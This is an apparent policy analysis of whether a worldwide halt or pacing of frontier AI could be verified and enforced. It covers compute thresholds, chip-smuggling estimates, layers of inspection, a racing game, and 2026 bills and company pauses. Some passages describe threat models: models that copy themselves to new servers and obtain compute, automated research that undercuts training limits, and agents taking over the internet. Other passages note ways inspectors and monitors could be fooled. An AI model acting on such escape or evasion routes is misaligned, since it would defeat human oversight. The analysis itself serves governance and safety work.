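| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Ways to deceive chip monitors |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer running times | Distributed training; failure of limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can act and spread by itself | None | None |
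| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

No item in the hardware or political groups gets the worst rating. A government that refuses inspectors can later admit them, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded or make researchers forget a better training method. The ratings are Barnett's own judgments rather than measurements, and Barnett works for an institute that wants a halt.

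The developments also reinforce each other. Eight of them, including lost chips, cheaper training and refused inspections, could lead directly to another, the training of a dangerous model. Barnett warns that governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell what a model will be able to do until it is trained. One early measure he recommends is discouraging chip sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centers.

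A training threshold can't contain a dangerous model that already exists, so governments would have to monitor inference too. A model that could copy itself to new servers and get its own computing power would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He doubts even these measures would be sure to work, partly because some data centers have shielding.

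### When AI does the research

A model that could do AI research would undermine a training threshold even if it were otherwise harmless. Its owner could run many copies on chips that the treaty allows for inference and have them look for training methods that need less compute. Interviews with human researchers would reveal little about this work. The copies might then design a dangerous successor small enough to train below the threshold. Barnett therefore counts such a model as itself catastrophically dangerous.

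How much damage this would do depends on whether the research sped itself up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI systems would have to take over more research tasks, or the remaining human work would slow progress. They would also have to do more work per chip, because the same chips would be spread over more tasks.

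Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition. A return above 1 means doubling the total research done so far more than doubles what the next round of research can draw on, so progress accelerates. For work per chip, the return is λη/β, where η is how much more work a chip does as AI technology improves, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

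His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for work per chip, which is barely enough for progress to keep accelerating. Both estimates are very uncertain, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress made the largest difference. Acceleration lasted in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth by that rate, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The disagreement over whether efficiency improves 3 or 60 times a year therefore affects this forecast as well as how long a threshold lasts.

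Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. If the best methods show their value only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, automated researchers would have to wait for chips just as human researchers do. Ho thinks this makes runaway progress less likely but still sees a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of training data would slow runaway progress but not stop it.

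These limits on compute are useful to a regulator. Inspectors who controlled the large clusters could deny automated researchers the experiments they needed most, although small experiments and better data would remain available. But a threshold could fail long before runaway progress began. If automated research only doubled the pace, so that efficiency rose ninefold a year instead of threefold, the compute needed to match the 2025 frontier would fall below the treaty's limit in less than three years instead of nearly six.

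## Whether hidden development would be detected

The less compute a dangerous model takes, the smaller the cluster a violator has to hide. A government checking on a rival would need to know where the rival's AI chips are, what they are doing and whether any are missing from the count. Inspectors could begin with existing tools, but tools that would show what a chip is computing are years from ready. Chip smuggling is the closest thing to a real test, and smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China despite American export controls.

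### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each country would declare its large clusters and what it had used them for. Inspectors would then check four things: that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centers had done no other large jobs, and that the country had no undeclared data centers. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so monitoring known data centers closely would achieve little if the country could easily hide another.

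Inspectors could look for undeclared jobs by comparing the chip-hours a data center has available with those used by its declared jobs. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the declared jobs account for only 6.5 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 40 percent of its peak, the remaining 700,000 chip-hours are enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty. An inspector who could measure the data center's activity only to within 10 percent could not rule out such a run.

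Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for months, partly so that inspectors could leave smaller users alone. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the draft treaty's limit. The system is therefore better suited to a rule about frontier models than to a limit as low as the treaty's.

### Six layers of verification

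Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that depend on technology and three that depend on people. Each layer could in principle do all four checks, so one might catch what another missed.

One layer would use security features inside the chips to keep a signed record of the chips' work. Some AI chips can already refuse to start with unapproved software, and some can process data without revealing it to the machine's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such features in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies, and a hardware flaw usually can't be repaired, so the affected chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

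Another layer would record samples of the data that passes between chips, using devices that both countries had examined. The strongest version would require companies to redesign the hardware around the chips. A third technical layer would measure power use, heat and other physical signs, then compare them with the readings expected from the declared jobs. These sensors could be fitted to existing chips, but precise measurement might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

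Inspectors using sensors would also rerun random pieces of the declared work on a small cluster guarded by both sides. The owner's guards would let little more than a pass or fail out, and the inspectors' guards would make sure nobody had altered the machines. If 5 percent of the pieces were false, rerunning 60 of them would expose at least one with a probability of about 95 percent. A cheat might still invent records that pass this test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such records as an unsolved problem.

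Whistleblowing, staff interviews and ordinary spying are the layers of detection that depend on people, and they need no new technology. Frontier projects employ many people. OpenAI credited 287 of its contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. For a secret team of 20, it would be 18 percent.

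Real employees are less likely to talk than this suggests, because a state can vet and watch all of them at once. The Soviet biological weapons program, for example, violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about fourteen years before a defector exposed it. AI systems that do the work of engineers would also leave fewer people to interview.

### What exists and what is only proposed

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, based on published research rather than new tests. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version is ready and a secure one is not.

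| Purpose | Usable now | Needs engineering work | Needs research, or only an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Trade records, power monitoring, on-site inspection | Chip registry, location checks by software | Location checks that resist physical tampering |
| Learning what chips do | Cloud billing records, software that recognizes training when the owner cooperates | Software that recognizes disguised training | Operation counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model |
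| Stopping forbidden use | Export controls, closing cloud accounts | Limits on cluster size through outside infrastructure | Remote off-switches, training runs that need several governments' approval |

The tools a treaty would need most are mainly in the last column. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip controls, and four more years to deploy them widely enough. Even the fastest schedule takes five and a half years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a given training run would by then need about one four-hundredth of the compute it needs today.

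Software that recognizes AI training depends heavily on the cooperation of data center owners. It identified training with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has tested it systematically against owners who disguise their work. Even without disguise, it would produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of a data center's 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of training runs and 5 percent of other jobs. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, and inspectors would have to investigate all 68.

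Ansari rates on-site inspection as ready, while Baker and colleagues consider inspections for hidden clusters only a supplement to stronger methods. Both can be right, because inspectors can count the chips in a building without new technology but first have to know which building to visit.

### Finding the chips

Supply-chain records are the best starting point for detecting hidden development. A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and track it from manufacture to destruction. Because so few factories make advanced chips, governments could register new ones there. Barnett expects chips already sold to be much harder to track. He also warns that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to let rivals into military data centers.

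Electricity use and heat can reveal a large site. A 145,000-chip cluster for a frontier training run would draw about 120 megawatts, but 1,000 H100s would draw less than one megawatt, which would be unremarkable for a factory. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. According to Ansari, no published study has estimated how often these readings would cause false alarms.

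Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and construction work, and infrared images can show waste heat. Hiding a data center underground would cost more and involve more contractors, any of whom might talk. Evading one method can therefore make another more effective, which is the main reason Baker and colleagues want several layers of detection.

A chip can also help show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

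Nvidia has begun requiring specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software called Fleet Intelligence, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report from December 2026. The software collects network delays, power use, temperature and other readings, signs them with a certificate built into each chip, and sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia and American officials can then check whether the chips are still at the data center named on the export license.

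This will do little to find chips that have already disappeared, because a chip that isn't connected to the system sends no replies. The missing replies would raise an alarm without showing where the chip had gone. Under a treaty, China would have little reason to trust measurements that an American company collected and checked, so both countries would have to examine the software and the servers.

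Checking a chip's location doesn't identify the customer using it. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data center capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to a report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A chip there could be at the location specified in its export license while a company in China uses it. In November 2026 the American government began requiring foreign data centers that serve customers in certain countries to identify those customers.

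### Smuggling as a test

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips and would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 and compares that number to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

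Epoch combined two calculations. One started with indictments and news investigations that together alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or had disappeared. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling had come to light. It based that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was a median of 530,000.

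The other calculation multiplied the number of vendors on China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell. Epoch allowed for 20 to 200 vendors in 2025, most of them selling between a few hundred and 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that buyers imported without a vendor, its median estimate was 700,000 chips.

These medians are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. If investigators had detected 10 percent of all smuggling, the first calculation would give a total eight times as high as if they had detected 80 percent. Epoch says the evidence isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth. The similarity between Epoch's results and those of CNAS, a Washington think tank, is only weak confirmation, because Epoch adapted its market calculation from CNAS (2025), which gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024.

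Mismatched customs records may also point to smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently or recording different origins for the same shipment. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but it doesn't show what the shipments contained.

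Physical inspections have had mixed results. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch cites, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found only about 86,000. American authorities are investigating whether the company diverted chips to China. Nobody has shown publicly where the missing 50,000 went, and Epoch's calculation allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Nvidia's checks could reveal the shortfall only because there were reliable records of how many chips should have been there.

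In another case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of helping to send Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian buyer. The accused allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying labels from real ones. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the buyer didn't have the 100 megawatts of data center space its servers needed, which officials think should have been a warning. Nvidia replies that a new company may reasonably buy equipment before it has a place to put it.

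These inspections were weaker than inspections under a treaty would be. Local salespeople from Nvidia or Super Micro, who had a reason to keep the customer happy, often carried them out, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers. Inspectors from a rival government would have a much stronger reason to check what was inside a server.

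### What smuggling shows about a treaty

Export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips but have not cut it off. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips amount to only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, and they can cost buyers one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Smuggling on that scale is a partial failure for a policy meant to keep China behind, but a treaty meant to stop every dangerous training run would have to do much better.

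American officials have been trying to keep restricted chips out of China, but selling them is legal there, and some buyers make little effort to hide. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found records of Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. If both governments wanted to keep a treaty, Chinese police could close the gray market, Chinese customs officers could share their records, and inspectors could enter Chinese data centers. Far fewer chips would probably go missing.

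A government that cheated secretly would be harder to catch than today's smugglers. It could buy directly, without the vendors and public contracts that journalists and researchers now rely on, which would remove the evidence behind half of Epoch's estimate.

Earlier chip smuggling would also cause trouble for honest governments. If a treaty had been signed at the end of 2025, there would already have been 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China, by Epoch's median estimate. The Chinese government might not have known where all of them were. It could have offered owners an amnesty for registering their chips, but American inspectors who found an unregistered cluster would still have had to decide whether the owner had broken the law or the state had violated the treaty.

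### Missiles, chips and files

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each. Agreed rules set how many warheads each missile or bomber counted as carrying. The two countries exchanged lists of these weapons and their locations. They watched silos and submarine bases by satellite, inspectors visited the sites, and an American team lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. Under a later treaty, New START, inspectors could also choose a deployed missile and count the warheads on it.

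Several of these methods would work for AI. Governments could exchange lists of data centers, watch the exits of chip factories and make surprise visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and checks buildings for hidden rooms during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing both at data centers.

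Chips are harder to count than missiles because there are millions of them and a person can carry one in a bag. START inspectors only had to count weapons, because a missile in a silo counted toward the limit whatever its owner intended. Chips also have innocent uses, so AI inspectors would have to establish what they had been used for since the last visit, as well as how many there were.

The START treaties limited deployed warheads and the large missiles and bombers that carried them, but not warheads in storage, which were the easiest to hide. When the United States retired B-52 bombers under START, it cut them up and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph. Model weights are even easier to hide than stored warheads. A developer could wipe a drive in front of inspectors, but this would not prove that no other copy existed.

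Research leaves even less to inspect, so verifying a treaty's limits on it would depend heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Nuclear inspectors need such help too. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

### What missing chips would allow

How complete a count of chips has to be depends on the training run it is meant to prevent. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as before, and that all the missing chips are in one cluster. The draft treaty assumes that chips are two and a half times as fast, which would divide every time in the table by 2.5.

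| Missing chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit | Time to repeat the largest known run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 160,000 | 4 hours | 90 days |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 22 days |

The 160,000 chips in the table are about 1 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Inspectors who had accounted for 99 percent of the world's chips could still have missed enough to repeat a frontier run in three months. They would have had to find all but about 1,000 chips, or 0.006 percent of the total, to be sure that nobody could exceed the draft treaty's limit within a month.

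But a violator would have to bring the missing chips together. The 660,000 in Epoch's median estimate went to many buyers, so no single Chinese developer has all of them. Distributed training might eventually make scattered chips easier to use, but a project on the scale of 2025's largest run would still need a great many sites and people, so inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services would have several chances to notice it.

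Much smaller groups could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. According to a New York Times report cited by Epoch AI, one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. If those were H100s, 300 of them could reach the limit in a little over three months. The cluster would draw about a quarter of a megawatt and could run with a small staff, so power records and interviews would be of limited use to inspectors, who would have to rely mainly on chip records, location checks and informers.

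Investigators would also have to act quickly. Prosecutors say that $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China in April and May 2025, but they did not announce charges until 2026. American officials had stopped shipments to the buyer long before the charges, so they already had suspicions. But a violator with 10,000 unregistered chips could break the treaty's limit in three days. Investigators might not prove the violation until months later, and by then the violator could have copied the model's weights.

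## Whether governments would impose a restriction and keep to it

Inspectors are useful only if governments want a restriction and expect their rivals to keep to it. In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law limiting how capable a model its companies could build. Members of Congress had proposed such limits, which President Trump opposed, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits of their own design.

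### Racing or holding back

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race toward AGI or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because a race is expensive and dangerous. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0. The payoff for racing alone depends on what leaders believe. Those who expect a lasting military advantage might put it at 4, and those who fear losing control of the system might put it at 2.

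| One state's choice | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, expecting to control AGI | 4 | 1 |
| Race, fearing loss of control | 2 | 1 |

If a state gets 4 points for racing alone, it does one point better by racing, whatever the other state does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. If a state gets only 2 for racing alone, its best choice depends on the other state. If the other holds back with probability p, holding back yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one half. Two frightened governments could still race if each thought the other probably would.

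Verification can help even if leaders still put the prize at 4. Suppose inspectors have a two-thirds chance of catching a violator early enough for the other state to join the race, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on a state that holds back then yields only 2 on average, and the victim gets an average of two-thirds of a point instead of nothing. Each state therefore does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 25 percent. Inspectors who missed a third of violations could still discourage cheating, though they could not guarantee either state's safety.

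Governments can change course every year. This usually makes cooperation easier, because a state that cheats now can expect retaliation later. But that threat would not deter cheating if nobody could catch up with the first state to build AGI.

Some heads of AI companies say they would support pausing or slowing down if others did the same. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Better ways to verify that others had paused could change what such people do, but would do less to persuade a leader who sees little danger in AGI.

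### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He probably meant AI in general, since "superintelligence" is his new official term for it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he considers the AI industry critical to global competition and an engine of the American stock market. A president with those beliefs would put the value of racing alone closer to 4 than to 2.

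The American government has nevertheless begun to talk to China about AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and said it would encourage further cooperation. Amodei (2026) welcomed both steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The American government called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

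A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. Scher and colleagues suggest similar secure lines between officials as an early step toward their treaty. But a hotline would not require either country to train smaller models or to let the other inspect its data centers.

China already regulates AI, but mainly the services that companies offer to the public. Rules from 2023 require many chatbots to undergo a security assessment before launch, but exempt models that a developer keeps for its own research. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model without breaking those rules, as long as it did not release the model.

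### Chip export policy

Export controls let the American government limit China's AI development without China's consent, but the policy has changed often. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license. In May it withdrew a Biden administration rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. By August it was willing to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip, for a 25 percent share.

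The executive branch made all these decisions, and it could reverse them without asking Congress. Several bills would put tighter controls into law. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in late November 2026 Congress was negotiating over three of them, which it might add to a defense bill that had to pass by the end of the year. They would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three. A bipartisan Senate bill on chip exports went to the Senate Banking Committee in April, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

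A president could not end an 18-month ban by signing a deal with Nvidia unless Congress gave him that power. But 18 months is short compared with the decades Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last.

Export controls, unlike a halt, slow China down while American companies carry on. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it negotiates with China over safety. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the research and careers organization 80,000 Hours, thinks stricter controls would strengthen the American position in treaty talks. This is plausible, because China would have something to gain by signing. But stricter controls could also backfire, because a government that cannot buy chips may conclude that its rival intends to win the race. In the two-state example, it would then lower its estimate of p.

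### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, according to the official summary cited in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is ten times the limit in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, but a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run of 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then in about three and a half years a developer could match that run's results while staying below the threshold.

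The definition of superintelligence changed while Sanders and Casar were preparing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI. Common Dreams quotes a later version covering AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, so a company could argue that a system only as good as a skilled professional was legal. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, however well it does on other tasks.

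The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had issued rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet, changed or disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their permission to operate.

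This arrangement would give the president a lot of influence over how long the pause lasted. A president could shorten it by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence. Until it had them, the United States would hold back alone, which is the worst outcome in the two-state example. Export controls would limit the harm, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind.

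The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the bill's supporters, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Tom's Guide reports that the bill was still in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass by early January 2027.

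Other bills would interfere less with development. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have placed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP under federal oversight. The Secretary of Energy could have proposed a different definition, but Congress would have had to approve it. Developers might have found more efficient methods before Congress could vote to lower the threshold.

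### Britain's private member's bill

Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. Mondaq (2026) reports that the nonprofit ControlAI drafted it. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage British security by overriding or evading human authorities, and restrict resources that could help someone build one. The ban depends on what a system could do to the government, so a developer could not escape it by training an equally capable system with less compute. But officials would have to judge an unfinished system's abilities to know whether the ban applied.

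This is a private member's bill, so the government did not propose it, and few such bills become law without the government's help. The government has already rejected weaker amendments from the House of Lords that would have let a minister shut down AI systems or data centers in an emergency. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office said that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere.

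The Cabinet Office is right that Britain could not impose a worldwide halt. A British ban could still affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though Google might move the work to California.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. It asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess their safety, according to the Associated Press, and allows for later regulation. Companies can ignore it without breaking any law. Trump has described his approach as "self-policing".

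In June, he had signed an executive order on sharing frontier models with the government before their release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that this process is also voluntary.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause training from 10^25 FLOP upward | In committee in Congress |
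| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban superintelligence in Britain and restrict what people need to build it | Introduced in Parliament without government sponsorship |
| White House accord | Have auditors assess safety | Signed, voluntary |
| US–China hotline | Report AI incidents | Announced, with no limit on development |
| Three chip export bills | Track chips, restrict equipment and ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months | Under negotiation for the defense bill |
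| June executive order | Let the government see models before their release | In effect, voluntary |

Nothing in the table had legally stopped anyone from training a larger model. The chip export bills were closest to becoming law, but they would limit China's access to hardware and leave American developers free to keep training larger models.

### Pacing and halting

In 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked governments to pace the development of frontier AI, and "pacing" became the industry's word for a slowdown. Pacing is much milder than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and would let outsiders confirm this.

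Anthropic had moved toward this position in stages. In 2025 it supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests. The following June, Amodei (2026) proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government test frontier models as it tests aircraft, and block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. By September he also wanted to slow development. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and he thought a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

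He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders asked for a six-month pause, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His opinion supports the view that a later delay is more useful, but his company spent the years in between building those models.

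The September essay proposed outside evaluators with "employee-like access" at every frontier company, an agreement among democracies to limit the rate of progress, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Companies in the same market can break competition law by agreeing to slow down, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out ideas for a law. Regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a model that was too dangerous, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei would rather base limits on what models can do than on compute, but he would let a government agency choose the thresholds. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable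 model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It calls for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

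Perplexity would be difficult to use as a legal limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the measure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also gives governments no specific role and sets out no consequences for a company that broke the rules.

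Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that pacing is worthwhile. The lead writers, who work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, fear that badly designed rules could do more harm than good. They would prepare now but slow research only if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. The preparations include better verification technology, which would also help a government that later wanted a halt.

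| Proposal | When a limit would apply | What would have to stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Immediately, from 10^25 FLOP upward | Advanced development until rules exist; superintelligence permanently | A federal department |
| Amodei | When a model passes a capability threshold without matching safety | Its training or use; research with much more capable models for 60 to 90 days | A government agency |
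| OpenAI | At thresholds based partly on perplexity | Progress past the threshold until safeguards exist | Developers, by agreement |
| Fist and colleagues | When automated AI research becomes severely risky | The riskiest research | Government, through incentives |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar replied to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts and repeated his call for a ban. Under Amodei's plan, a developer that passed every safety test could eventually build superintelligence, which the Sanders and Casar bill would never allow.

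### The pauses so far

OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Its leaders complain that they have to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers are as careful. In terms of the two-state example, OpenAI held back without knowing p.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would cut Anthropic's lead almost in half.

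The delay looks smaller compared with the pace of the whole field. The auditing organization METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the company had made no progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have brought as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wholly inadequate and compares the industry to a driver near a cliff in thick fog, who needs to stop the car rather than slow it slightly. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself, over which the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. The waiting period that Amodei wants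 Congress to impose would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. Both figures are upper limits, because developers could still make progress with their older models during each wait.

Anthropic describes its measures as experiments and can end them at any time. OpenAI decided itself when to stop and restart. These pauses show that a leading company can hold back for weeks without collapsing, but they are poor evidence that several companies would do so for years.

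### Commercial motives

Companies can profit from asking for a slowdown. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and Amodei openly tries to use that appeal to push the whole industry to improve. Tighter export controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Limits on all companies could also protect the current leaders, as critics of licensing warn.

Anthropic has more reason than most companies to think about how its decisions look, because it joined the stock market on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, WPXI reports. They were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

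In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic for racing while it asks everyone to slow down. Anthropic keeps racing because it believes it can influence its rivals most when it leads the field. Thezvi thinks its racing draws other companies in, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for this.

The commercial reasons to keep racing are at least as strong. Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips and when it can sell them in China. A company that is behind has good reason to reject limits that would keep it behind. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the White House accord, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model.

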